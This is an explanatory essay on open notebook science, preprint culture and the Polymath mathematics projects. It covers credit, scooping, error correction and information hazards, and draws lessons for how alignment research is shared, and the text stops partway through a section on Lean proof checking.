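# What open notebook science and preprint culture teach about alignment research norms

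## How research findings become public

Open notebook science means putting the whole primary record of a research project online as the researchers make it, including failed experiments. A preprint is a complete paper that its authors make public before formal peer review, or without it. Both practices disclose research earlier than the more familiar routine, in which a scientist works in private, sends a finished paper to a journal, waits for other experts to review it, and reaches the public only if the journal accepts it. The first scientific journals date from 1665, and refereed articles were still the main channel of scientific communication when Aman (2013), in *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication*, studied how much time preprints save.

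AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They study how to give a system the right goals in training and how to detect when it has learned different ones.

Much of this research appears first outside journals. Researchers post it on the Alignment Forum, a public website where readers comment and vote on posts. AI companies put reports on their own websites, and many papers go up on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, before any conference or journal has reviewed them. Chemists, mathematicians, biologists and physicists have tried similar practices, some for decades, and their experience is evidence about what alignment researchers can expect.

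### One finding, five degrees of publicness

Suppose that a chemist who works on a malaria drug notices one afternoon that a pinch of cheap salt doubles the yield of a reaction. (The chemist and the salt are invented.)

At first, a chemist's finding about a reaction exists only in her private notebook. Only her supervisor and labmates can read and check it, and they will probably check it only if they need the reaction themselves. She gets no credit outside the laboratory. If a chemist elsewhere publishes the same finding next month, others will not recognize her as the discoverer, even though her notebook page has an earlier date.

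She could post public research notes, which are short, dated, unfinished results that a researcher or laboratory chooses to post. Hers might be three paragraphs and a graph, reporting that the salt seems to work and that she does not know why. Anyone can read the notes and test the claim, but nobody is obliged to test it. Readers do not see the runs she left out. The date supports her claim to have been first, but how much credit she gets depends on whether other chemists think they ought to cite a web post.

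An open notebook gives outsiders everything the researchers themselves have, a condition the chemist Jean-Claude Bradley set when he named the practice in 2006. If four runs worked, two failed, and the balance was out of calibration one morning, a reader can look all of that up. That is enough detail for a stranger to find a weighing error, or for a rival to finish the project first. Every entry is dated, so it is easy to establish who did what, but a hiring committee may not care, because in many fields careers still depend on papers. The researcher may also lose the chance of a patent, since patent law treats a web page as disclosure. A second group that follows the notebook day by day may pick up the researcher's methods and mistakes, which would make its agreement with the original results weaker evidence. Some large scientific collaborations forbid their members to talk to competing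 teams for this reason.

Months later she writes a complete paper and uploads it as a preprint. Physicists had mailed printed drafts to colleagues for comment for decades before Paul Ginsparg automated the exchange in 1991 by setting up arXiv, at first only for high-energy physics. Anyone can read her preprint, and other chemists can cite it at once. The server's moderators may reject a submission that is plainly out of place, but they do not check whether the salt works, so readers have to check for themselves. Aman found that articles in the *Annals of Mathematics* with an earlier preprint received their first citation about six weeks sooner, on average, than articles without one. In the *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications*, the gap was twelve weeks. The preprints may not account for the whole gap, because mathematicians who post them may differ from those who do not.

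The last stage is the peer-reviewed paper. An editor or committee chooses experts to assess the work, and the process ends in a decision to publish or reject it. The reviewers usually see the manuscript and perhaps the data, but they do not repeat the reaction. Publication brings the chemist the credit that universities and funders recognise most readily, although her audience may shrink if the journal charges for access and readers do not know about the free preprint.

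Few findings pass through all five stages. Most researchers never post notes or open their notebooks, many preprints never reach a journal, and some results go straight from a private notebook to a journal editor.

Priority is recognition as the first to make a finding public. Scooping is losing priority because another team publishes the same finding first, whether or not that team copied. The chemist's rival could scoop her by reading her open notebook, or by having the same idea independently and writing it up faster, and outsiders may not be able to tell which happened.

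Informal review is assessment through comments, votes, private feedback and replications (independent repeats of a study to see whether its result holds), with no one responsible for a decision. It can start within an hour of posting, or never start. Error correction is the whole process of finding a mistake, acknowledging it publicly and changing the record that readers rely on. Suppose a reader comments that the salt was contaminated and that the contaminant caused the reported effect. That comment begins the correction, but if the chemist never replies and the preprint stays unchanged, people will go on citing the original result.

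### Why scientists publish early and hide unfinished work

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists disclose their findings. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he described four norms that scientists hold each other to: claims are judged by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them; findings belong to the community; the institution restrains self-interest; and scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence. He called the second norm "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Discoverers give their findings away and keep only the recognition for having made them. That recognition depends on publication, because nobody can credit a discovery they have not heard of.

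Merton's example of a man who broke the norm of sharing is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had no bad motive and may simply have been modest. Aldous Huxley nevertheless found him "selfish and anti-social", and Merton took this criticism as a sign that the norm was real. Merton also argued that fraud was rare because fellow experts could test published results, rather than because science attracts unusually honest people. He based this on the history of science as he knew it and did not measure how much checking took place. Later surveys found that more than 90 per cent of scientists recognise the norm of sharing, though rather fewer consistently follow it.

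In *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (2003), the economist Paul David explains why only the first finder is rewarded for a discovery. A second miner who brings up a ton of coal deserves about as much pay as the first, he observes, but a second paper that repeats the first adds much less, though it may help confirm the result. Effort is also a poor guide to what research produces, so employers pay a basic salary and attach larger rewards, such as promotion and reputation, to new results. Scientists therefore race to be first, which gets findings out quickly. Other people can then check the findings sooner and waste less time on work that someone has already done.

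Scientists have long raced to be first with a discovery. Newton and Leibniz fought over credit for inventing calculus. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) dismissed as myth the belief that only modern scientists try to scoop their rivals. That belief had spread among readers of James Watson's memoir about the discovery of the structure of DNA.

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the credit scientists get for publishing first can also encourage secrecy. Heesen (2017) describes his argument in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* in order to dispute it. On Strevens's account, scientists want to publish a discovery at once, but until they make it they want to keep their data, techniques and half-formed hypotheses from competitors, who might use them to get there first. All scientists would do better if everyone shared, but each does better by holding back,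 which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strevens concludes that sharing before discovery needs something like a social contract to enforce it.

Heesen replies that intermediate results can earn credit too. He models a project as a series of stages, each yielding a publishable result. A scientist who finishes a stage can either publish the result, which earns credit but lets everyone else move on to the next stage, or keep it secret and get a head start. In the model, each stage takes a random amount of time, and a scientist's chance of finishing next depends on how fast she works, not on how long she has already spent.

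A simple case shows the trade-off. Two equally fast scientists face two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit, and the first scientist has just finished stage one.

- If she publishes, she has one unit in hand and an even chance of winning the second. Her average is 1 + ½ = 1.5 units.
- If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing stage two before her rival finishes stage one, in which case she collects both units. Otherwise the rival catches up, publishes stage one and takes the credit for it, and she has only an even chance at stage two. Her average is (½ × 2) + (½ × ½) = 1.25 units.

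In this small case, publishing brings more on average until the second stage is worth twice as much as the first, after which silence brings more. For example, if the second stage is worth five units, publishing brings an average of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 units, while silence brings (½ × 6) + (½ × 2.5) = 4.25.

Heesen's general result is that scientists have an incentive to share when credit is proportional to the difficulty of each stage. Whether this condition holds depends on the community as much as on the scientist. The chemist with the salt can post her notes without losing much if colleagues cite and reward small early results. But if they reserve nearly all credit for the final paper, Strevens's argument applies to her, and an open notebook helps her competitors while earning her little. Even publishing a halfway result carries some risk. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory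 of the laser before anyone had built one, and, as Heesen notes, they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred other teams on.

### When a true finding can do harm

On Merton's and David's accounts, the community gains when findings spread, even though secrecy may be rational for the individual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the exceptions information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines one as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, though it can also hurt people.

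He distinguished several forms of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail. The idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb could be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needed. An attention hazard can come from material that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a paper that singles out the most potent one shortens the search.

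Suppose the chemist's salt also doubles the yield of a nerve agent. Openness would then help a poisoner too. Her published failures would save him from repeating them, and he could learn from a successful replication that the method is reliable. Error correction would not solve this problem. Readers may stop relying on a false claim once a journal retracts it, but a correct recipe still works after the journal takes it down. Announcing the result while withholding the method would only partly help because, as David pointed out in a discussion of trade secrets, knowing that a thing can be done is already a step towards finding out how.

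Sharing a finding more widely usually helps, because each additional reader may use or check the work. But if the finding is hazardous, a single reader may do more damage than all the others can repair.

Alignment researchers know the concept, and the Alignment Forum's entry on it, *Information Hazards*, reproduces Bostrom's table of types. One type, the development hazard, is the risk that progress in a field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences, even if no particular enemy is waiting to use them. This bears closely on alignment research because a method for understanding or controlling an AI system might also help a company build a more powerful one. Researchers who share everything could speed up both kinds of work.

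Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. He did not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, or conclude that scientists should keep more secrets. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Secrecy has often served the people who impose it, and outsiders have reason to be suspicious when insiders say that publication would be dangerous. Bostrom also thought that making exceptions was itself hazardous, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and each convenient breach makes the next one easier. So a researcher who withholds a result owes some explanation of who could misuse it and how much withholding it would slow them down.

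### Five questions for each case

The arguments so far are mostly about incentives, and real episodes may not follow them. A scientist who opens a notebook may find that nobody reads it, let alone steals from it. Five questions make the episodes comparable:

1. Who received credit, and did work that people shared early count towards it?
2. Did anyone lose priority to another team, and did early sharing cause the loss or protect against it?
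3. Who found the mistakes, how long did that take, and did the correction reach the record that readers rely on?
4. How good was the work, and could readers tell the sound results from the poor ones?
5. Could the findings have helped someone do harm, and who decided what to release?

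## Open laboratory notebooks: UsefulChem and Open Source Malaria

Before 2005 Jean-Claude Bradley kept his results to himself until he published them, much as Strevens would expect. He was an organic chemist at Drexel University in Philadelphia who worked on nanotechnology and gene therapy and held several patents. In *Interview With Jean-Claude Bradley* (2010), he told the journalist Richard Poynder that his work had not done the good he had hoped for, and that he put this down partly to secrecy. His collaborator disagreed, so Bradley ended the collaboration and started again in the open.

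His new project, UsefulChem, began with a blog, before he had chosen a research problem. To find one, he searched chemistry articles for passages that described a pressing need. He settled on malaria, which drug companies neglected because most patients are poor. A nonprofit called Find-a-Drug gave him its data. It had used idle home computers to identify compounds likely to work against the parasite. Bradley later said he would never have gone into malaria research without working openly.

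### "No insider information"

Bradley named the practice "open notebook science" in a blog post in September 2006. Clinio and Albagli's *Open notebook science as an emerging epistemic culture* quotes the rule he gave there: "no insider information". The rule required his group to post every experiment within hours, including the failures. Clinio's *Cultures of Trial and Error* reports Bradley's estimate that 87% of his experiments would otherwise never have been shared outside the laboratory, because they had not given the expected result. He accepted that a scientist might have a compelling reason to withhold something, but his example was students' personal information, not dangerous chemistry.

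The owner of a partial notebook leaves out some experiments or posts them after a delay. Clinio and Albagli report that most early notebooks were of this sort. A reader can infer from a full notebook that nobody in the laboratory has done an experiment missing from it, but can't infer this from a partial notebook, because someone may have done the experiment without posting it.

Bradley first used the blog as his notebook, but it kept no record of changes. As he told A Blog Around The Clock in 2008, he moved to Wikispaces, a free wiki service that saved every version of a page with a timestamp his group did not control. Each experiment had its own page with the objective, the procedure and a log of who did what and when. Ideally the student wrote the log while the reaction was running. The page linked to the raw data in Google Spreadsheets.

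A published paper could then cite a single notebook page. Bradley's group made its candidate drugs with the Ugi reaction, which combines four ingredients in one pot. A paper the group wrote about the reaction drew on three batches of product and linked each spectrum to the notebook page for its batch. A reader who doubted a spectrum could look up how the chemist had made that sample.

### The solubility challenge

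Bradley's compounds were easiest to purify when they dropped out of solution on their own, which happens only if they dissolve poorly in the chosen solvent. Choosing a suitable solvent required solubility figures, but free and paid databases had few of them. In 2008 he launched the Open Notebook Science Challenge and asked students to measure the missing values and record the work in open notebooks. Judges commented on the notebooks and awarded $500 prizes, considering careful work and good answers to criticism as well as the number of measurements. By 2010 they had awarded ten prizes.

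The challenge had produced nearly 700 measurements by then, and values from the literature brought the database to more than 1,500. *Open Data, Open Source and Open Standards in chemistry* (2011) put the total at 1,932, and by February 2014 it had passed 7,600, though the later counts may also include literature values. About 100 visitors a day came looking for a particular solubility. In 2015, *Determination of Abraham model solute descriptors* used the measurements to describe how paired molecules of cinnamic acid dissolve, which nobody had done before for an acid of that class.

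When a measurement turned out to be bad, the group marked it DONOTUSE instead of deleting it, so ordinary searches skipped it but anyone could still inspect it. This put the correction in the record that readers relied on, which journals often fail to do. Bradley found an example of an uncorrected error when he asked a class to compare five sources for a common preparation. Several students reported a step that used ethyl acetate in a way that made no sense, because ethyl acetate does not mix with water. Bradley found the same mistake in major reference works and, as Clinio recounts, traced it to a 1903 paper.

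That episode is good evidence that printed errors can last a century, but weaker evidence for open notebooks, since Bradley caught the error by having students compare published sources. The solubility notebooks also had judges whose job was to read them, an advantage most later notebooks lacked.

### A reaction that nobody had tried

Matthew Todd, a chemist at the University of Sydney, was working on praziquantel, the standard drug for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. His students kept open notebooks too. Bradley and Andrew Lang, a mathematician who wrote software for UsefulChem, followed the notebooks and realised that the Ugi reaction could make the compounds Todd needed. Because Todd had posted all his experiments, they could be sure he had not tried it. They ran the reaction, but Todd then discovered that somebody had recently obtained a German patent on the process,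 so he could not use it.

The collaboration went well. Bradley and Lang saw what Todd needed without a meeting or a confidentiality agreement, and they did not repeat any of his work. But his notebook could only show them what his own laboratory had done. Neither group knew that the German inventor had already found the process, and a patent search might have made the experiment unnecessary.

Bradley drew a different lesson, about prior art, which is what the public already knows when someone applies for a patent. Prior art can defeat the application because an invention must be new. Bradley told Poynder that if his group had run the reaction three or four years earlier and posted it, they might have blocked the German patent. That is plausible, but the post would have had to predate the application, and someone would have had to show it to an examiner or a court. Årdal and Røttingen (2012)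 also point out in *Open Source Drug Discovery in Practice* that fighting a patent on public-domain knowledge can mean a costly trial.

### Praziquantel

Praziquantel tablets contain two mirror-image forms of the same molecule, only one of which kills the worms. The other contributes to side effects and makes the tablet extremely bitter, which is a problem because most people treated in mass programmes are children. The mixture cost about ten US cents a gram. A dose needs only half as much of the pure active form, so a manufacturer could spend about twenty cents a gram on it without making treatment more expensive.

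Todd posted the problem on a public website, The Synaptic Leap, in January 2006. Outsiders started only four of the site's 35 posts up to 2008. The project then won about $330,000 from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Australian government, and from January 2010 a full-time postdoctoral researcher supplied a steady flow of results to discuss. The outsiders' share of new posts rose from 10% to 30%. Todd also began to publicise the project around this time, so the money may not explain the whole rise.

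Outside contributors changed the direction of the research. *Resolution of Praziquantel* (Woelfle, Seerden and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Sydney laboratory had tried two ways of making only the useful mirror-image form of praziquantel and got stuck on both. Contributors favoured a cheaper approach called resolution. In this approach, chemists let the mixture of both forms develop, then add an acid that crystallises more readily with one than with the other. The laboratory lacked the equipment to measure how well this worked, so the team asked for help in online forums. In a chemists' group on LinkedIn, 11 scientists new to the project posted 20 comments. Syncom, a Dutch contract research company, offered to test a range of acids for free. The team sent it one gram of material, and Syncom found an acid that worked. Årdal and Røttingen report that the company did in weeks what would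 probably have taken months.

The Sydney chemists then switched to a more convenient acid. They recovered 33% of the material, out of a theoretical maximum of 50%, and more than 98% of what they recovered was the form they wanted.

Meanwhile the WHO had asked another contract laboratory to solve the same problem without contact with the open project. That laboratory also succeeded, by a similar route. Openness was therefore not necessary for a solution, and Woelfle and colleagues do not compare the cost or speed of the two searches. But the open project does show that a small laboratory without the right equipment could get expert help from people it had not known to ask. In 2011 the WHO was still testing both routes at kilogram scale and looking for a commercial partner.

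Årdal and Røttingen counted 37 contributors, only six of them from Todd's team. The 2011 paper has six authors, from Sydney, Syncom and the WHO, and lists the project's contributors in a supplement. So people who ran experiments could become authors, but someone who made a useful comment might only be listed in the supplement. For a later paper, the team tried self-nomination. In the public draft of *Synthesis of (R)-Praziquantel via a Catalytic, Asymmetric Pictet-Spengler Reaction*, Badiola, Robertson and colleagues invite people who helped to consider adding their own names, in alphabetical order, but don't say how much help is enough.

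### Open Source Malaria

In 2011 Todd and the nonprofit Medicines for Malaria Venture began a harder project, to discover a new drug instead of improving the manufacture of an old one. They started from compounds identified by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which had tested two million against the malaria parasite and made public thousands that showed activity. The project, Open Source Malaria, aimed to turn one of these into a candidate for a Phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people.

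*Open source drug discovery* (Robertson, Ylioja and colleagues, 2013) sets out the project's rules. All data are open, anyone can take part at any level, nobody takes out patents, and participants discuss the work in public where possible instead of by private email. No laboratory owns the project. Under one post, an undergraduate and a professor who had never met debated a point of theory as equals.

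Some of the compounds have proved scientifically useful. *Reaction hijacking inhibition of Plasmodium falciparum asparagine tRNA synthetase* (2024) explains how one of them, OSM-S-106, disables an enzyme that the parasite uses to build proteins. A review from November 2025, *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science*, describes the consortium as still active, studying several families of compounds and running offshoots for resistant bacteria and the fungal infection mycetoma. But the review calls the malaria compounds "potential antimalarial hits", which places them at an early stage of drug discovery fourteen years after the project began.

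### How the objections held up

Bradley answered the fear of scooping with a story about the telephone, which he took to show that detailed records make it easy to see who contributed what. The writer Seth Shulman argues that Alexander Graham Bell took a crucial idea from a patent filing by his rival Elisha Gray. Shulman's evidence is Bell's own notebook, which became public only in 1990. But this evidence came from the records of Bell, the man accused of taking the idea, and Gray's filing had not protected him. An open notebook can prove that its owner had a result on a certain day but not that a rival read it, and Robertson and colleagues concede that a rival's claim of ignorance is hard to disprove. They advise anyone who could be scooped quickly to consider another problem.

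Rachel Harding, a biochemist at the Structural Genomics Consortium, which shares its data and materials freely, had a better experience when she put her research on Huntington's disease online. In *Open notebook science can maximize impact for rare disease projects* (2019), she writes that the notebook led to collaborations with more than ten laboratories, and that date stamps on her results protected her from scooping. Hers is a single case from a small field. In *Open laboratory notebooks* (2019), Schapira and Harding accept that an open notebook probably raises the risk of being scooped, though nobody had yet measured by how much. Studies of races in structural biology have measured the effects of being scooped, but not how much an open notebook increases the risk.

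The objection about patents is correct, because in most countries a result can't be patented once it has been posted. In the United States, the researcher has a year after posting to apply. Bradley opposed making open notebooks compulsory for this reason, since American law allows universities to patent their research. He and Todd had also chosen problems where a patent was worth little. Praziquantel had been off patent since the 1990s, and Bradley picked malaria partly because there was no money in it. Their success is therefore weak evidence about fields where companies compete for large profits.

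Fears that journals would reject work already posted online proved exaggerated. In 2010 Bradley avoided the American Chemical Society's journals, which refused papers that had appeared as preprints. He suspected that they would accept a new paper based on an open notebook, but he had not tried. *Resolution of Praziquantel* appeared in a peer-reviewed journal although all its data were already online, and in 2016 Open Source Malaria published in *ACS Central Science*, one of the society's own journals. Peer-reviewed papers remained the main source of credit. Bradley listed his unreviewed work for tenure committees and let them judge it, but he agreed that a scientist was safe only while continuing to publish reviewed papers.

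A subtler objection is that shared notebooks weaken independent replication, because a group that follows another's notebook may copy its mistakes. Journals do not prevent this either. The ethyl acetate mistake of 1903 spread through trusted reference works. But errors in a live notebook can spread sooner, before anyone has had time to catch them.

The praziquantel project suggests that a funder can remedy this by keeping one team away from an open notebook on purpose, although the funder then pays for some of the work twice. The WHO's second laboratory had no contact with the Sydney team, so its success was separate evidence that resolution could work at low cost. If its chemists had been reading Todd's notebook, the similarity of the two routes would have meant little. But a full notebook helps when the aim is only to repeat a particular experiment, because the second chemist needs the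 exact procedure.

Many open notebooks attracted little discussion, although critics had also warned that they would give scientists too much to read. Årdal and Røttingen examined a large tuberculosis project in India whose members kept 363 notebooks on a site that required a login, and 95% of the notebooks had no comments. The members may have settled questions in meetings before they posted. Schapira and Harding report very few comments on the consortium's notebooks too, although one record had 821 visitors and 324 downloads. Todd got more discussion, with half of all new posts on the praziquantel site drawing a comment. He regularly summarized what the project needed next so that newcomers did not have to dig through old entries. Simply expecting readers may have had some effect, since one of his contributors spent longer checking results before he posted them.

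### Few notebooks, and some of them lost

Bradley told A Blog Around The Clock in 2008 that he did not expect most researchers to adopt full openness soon. Most did not, but a few laboratories followed him, including Cameron Neylon's in Britain and Steve Koch's in New Mexico. The Structural Genomics Consortium made the most organised attempt. After Harding had kept her notebook for two years, the consortium opened a shared site in January 2018 with 12 scientists. By December it had 23, from six institutions. Harding admits that many scientists who start an open notebook soon abandon it or stop updating it regularly.

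Bradley died in 2014. By 2019, according to Schapira and Harding, readers could still open his notebook but not the wiki that held its raw data. Bradley had recognized the risk of relying on free services. Lang had written software to copy the notebook and its spreadsheets, and the group regularly placed snapshots in Drexel's library and turned the archive into books. Such copies can preserve the data, but they don't fix links in published papers to pages that no longer exist. Todd's group had a similar problem on a smaller scale, as dead links accumulated across its many websites.

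The consortium tried to avoid this by separating the notebook from the website. Its scientists explain each experiment in a blog post for general readers and deposit the full record in Zenodo, a public archive hosted by the physics laboratory CERN. Each record gets a permanent identifier. Scientists cannot alter a deposited record but can add a corrected version, so a reader who follows an old citation still finds the original.

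## Solving mathematics on public blogs: the Polymath projects

Most open notebooks in chemistry drew few comments. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, proposed an experiment that depended on them, which he called the Polymath Project. He would post a hard problem on his blog, and anyone with anything to say about it could reply. In a later *Nature* article, quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen named Linux and Wikipedia as the inspiration. Writing software or an encyclopedia divides naturally into small jobs, but Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could also solve a problem that does not.

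### Tic-tac-toe in many dimensions

The first task was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Gowers compared the theorem to a solitaire game of tic-tac-toe in which the player tries to lose (Scientific American, *Project Polymath*, 2010). On an ordinary board, she can fill six of the nine squares with X's without making a line of three. A board with three cells to a side has 27 cells in three dimensions and 59,049 in ten. According to the theorem, as the number of dimensions grows, the largest share of the board she can fill without making a line shrinks towards zero. The same is true of boards with longer sides.

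Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the existing proof relied on sophisticated tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary one. At first he aimed only to prove a special case by an approach he suggested, or to explain why the approach failed.

He set twelve rules, and later projects adapted them in the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*. A comment should contain one new step that somebody else can take over, and explaining why an idea fails counts as a step. Contributors should post half-formed thoughts, even wrong ones. Anyone who plans to think about part of the problem alone for a long time should tell the others. Settled results go on a wiki. Under these rules, mathematicians publish the hunches and partial results that could help a competitor, which Strevens expects scientists to hide. Nobody needed a rule about dangerous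 findings, because a proof about tic-tac-toe probably couldn't do any harm.

According to Browne's *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*, Gowers announced after about six weeks and 800 comments that the group had probably solved the problem. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments on the blogs of Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had taken a leading role. The group had proved the whole theorem, using a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested. Writing up the proof was slower because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. The preprint appeared that October, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2012.

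A few days into the project, Gowers wrote that it was to normal research "as driving is to pushing a car". He had hoped for dozens of contributors but got only a handful, all of whom he knew personally. Nielsen found 23 people with notable contributions on the project's timeline, while *Scientific American* reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work.

### Who moved the work forward

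A later statistical study of five projects that led to reviewed papers found the same pattern. Each project had between 57 and 199 contributors and between 545 and 3,363 posts. The most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts in four of the projects, while in Polymath4 it took the most active fifth to reach that share. People mostly replied to others who were about as active as themselves.

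Counting posts gives a typo correction the same weight as a breakthrough, so the researchers also tried to measure influence. They compiled a dictionary of about 25,000 mathematical terms, mainly from the titles of Wikipedia pages, and listed the terms in each post. They measured the similarity of two posts by dividing the number of terms the posts share by the number of distinct terms that appear in either. For example, if one post mentions primes, sieves and parity, and another mentions sieves, parity and Bessel functions, they share two of four terms, so their similarity is 0.5.

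Each post gets two averages. The first, ν, is its average similarity to earlier posts, with older posts weighted less. The second, ξ, is its average similarity to later posts. The post's innovation score is −ξ log ν, which is high when it differs from earlier posts and resembles later ones. If two posts have the same ξ, one with ν = 0.01 scores twice as high as one with ν = 0.1.

The researchers classed the top quarter of posts as innovative and checked whether each group wrote more of them than its total number of posts would predict. In Polymath1, Polymath4 and Polymath8, the most active contributors wrote more than expected. In Polymath15 the next most active group did best, and in Polymath5 the occasional contributors did. So someone who posts only a few times can redirect a project, but this does not always happen.

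The study also found that the number of posts rose faster than the number of participants. Days with twice as many people had about 2.75 times as many posts. The researchers took this as a sign that occasional contributors make the regulars more productive. It may also be that an exciting development attracts more people and gives everyone more to write about.

The innovation score is only a rough guide to influence. It would be high for a mistaken idea that everyone spends a week refuting but low for a good summary of the discussion, which repeats earlier terms but might let newcomers join in. The score also misses work that people did away from the blog, and it may underrate arguments written mostly in symbols because they contain few dictionary terms. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, warn that researchers across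 the field can easily pick something countable first and decide afterwards what it measures.

Even people with mathematical training find it hard to spot the important comments. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to identify comments that Polymath participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as the best computer programs, which were far from perfect.

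### An author who does not exist

Gowers set the authorship policy before anyone had proved anything. His last rule, quoted in Oxford University Press's *The final piece of the puzzle*, was that any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym with a link to the entire discussion, even if a few people had supplied most of the ideas. The group became D.H.J. Polymath, after the initials of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the polymath blog's rules, the pseudonym is used because nobody could assess each person's contribution objectively.

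This avoided quarrels, but it gave contributors little to put on a CV. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, joined Polymath8, a project on the gaps between prime numbers, before he had tenure. In the participants' retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), he wrote that he considered himself a co-author of the project's second phase but did not know whether his tenure committee would agree. James Maynard, who had no permanent post, thought hiring committees might give him little credit and kept other research going. Some colleagues told Gergely Harcos, who was more senior, that a paper published under a pseudonym did not deserve much effort, but he found that his part in Polymath8 attracted far more attention than his other work. The participants meant to publish the retrospective as D.H.J. Polymath too, but the journal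 asked for their real names.

In Heesen's model, scientists share intermediate results if those results earn credit in proportion to their difficulty. A good Polymath comment was a signed, dated intermediate result, but the paper credited a fictional author. Experts who had followed the discussion could still recognise who had done what, and Tao says many did. A hiring committee from outside the field would have had to read hundreds of comments to work this out.

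Gowers told Browne much the same. He said that academic incentives do not really reward small contributions to large projects. He added that participants are hard to attract, so a project tends to need an organiser with a high profile on social media, and that a project takes a great deal of time. By then he had not organised one for more than three years.

### What a public date can protect

Gowers had expected little danger of scooping in open collaboration, because everyone could see where the ideas came from. Tao made a similar point about plagiarism. The first project supports their view. While the group was still writing up its proof, the mathematician Tim Austin released a preprint with another proof of the theorem, and he cited Polymath1 as crucial to his work.

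In 2017, a PhD supervisor complained on the polymath blog that two people had benefited from a project's online discussion and then posted a preprint with the same title as the project, leaving the other contributors without credit. Tao called this unfortunate but thought that a Polymath discussion offered better protection than a workshop, where someone can borrow an idea without leaving a record. This is only the supervisor's side. If it is accurate, the blog's timestamps could have proved where the ideas came from, but a student who had contributed would still have had no paper.

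A dated post also cannot stop someone who has the same idea or a better one. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The Polymath8 project lowered that number to 4,680. While the group was proofreading its paper, Maynard announced a simpler method that lowered it to 600. He had read several of the project's posts but had tried to avoid competing with it, and his method grew out of ideas he had worked on months earlier. Tao had independently been reaching similar conclusions. Maynard and the group agreed to publish separately and then work together, and they lowered the number to 246. The project lost its record, but its openness made it easy for Maynard to join.

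### Polymath5: a failure that became useful

In the early 1930s Paul Erdős posed a puzzle about endless sequences of +1s and −1s. If the signs simply alternate, +1, −1, +1, −1, the running total is always 1 or 0. But every second term is −1, so if you add up only those, the total falls without limit. Erdős suspected that for any sequence and any limit, you can find a spacing (every second term, every seventh, every hundredth) at which the running total passes the limit in one direction or the other. He offered $500 for a solution.

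Polymath5 took up Erdős's problem in 2010 and had fizzled out by 2012. In September 2015 Tao, who had taken part, posted a proof that combined his own work with some of the project's arguments. He also built on results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, and on Uwe Stroinski's suggestion that a recent paper by Matomäki, Radziwiłł and Tao might be relevant to the problem.

Tao acknowledged all of this in his paper. The Oxford University Press article nevertheless predicts that history will record simply that Tao solved the problem. People who read the public record can give a fairer account, but there is no guarantee that anyone will read it.

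Polymath5 is good evidence that an unsuccessful project can leave something useful behind. It is weaker evidence for the value of the public archive, since Tao had taken part in the project and already knew the arguments. Polymath7, which also stalled, is a better example of the archive's value. A paper written outside the project used its ideas about the "hot spots" conjecture, with the participants' permission.

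The sources differ on how many projects led to published papers. Browne counts 16 projects, three of which did. The statistical study gives six in one place but lists only five elsewhere (Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15). The difference may come from what people count as a project's own paper. Tao published the solution to Polymath5's problem under his own name, and the retrospective lists the Polymath4 paper under the names of three mathematicians. Even on the highest count, ten of the 16 projects produced no reviewed paper. According to the retrospective, several began well but met obstacles that nobody could overcome, and then lost their participants' attention.

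### Mistakes in public

Contributors had to get used to being wrong in front of their colleagues. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Andrew Sutherland of MIT more than once wished he could take back something obviously wrong he had posted. Neither regretted joining in, and readers caught many slips quickly. Mathematicians also used the Polymath format to examine a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open question in computer science. They reached a strong consensus that its author probably couldn't fix the errors.

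Long arguments were harder to check. The first Polymath8 paper was 163 pages long. Emmanuel Kowalski, one of the participants, went through it line by line, recalculated every constant and found one minor mistake. The journal's referees then found a few more, so formal peer review was still useful after months of public discussion and Kowalski's check. Kowalski feared that a similar paper without a leader like Tao could have serious errors, because people who each wrote one section might not understand the rest.

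Each additional participant could also introduce mistakes. According to Hartnett (2026) in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, the only safeguard was a moderator who checked everything by hand. This limited a project to the size its moderators could manage, and Tao came to think that a computer needed to do the checking.

### Letting a machine check the strangers

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and theorems already proved. Even obvious facts need a formal proof. When Tao learned Lean in 2023, he had to look up a proof that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

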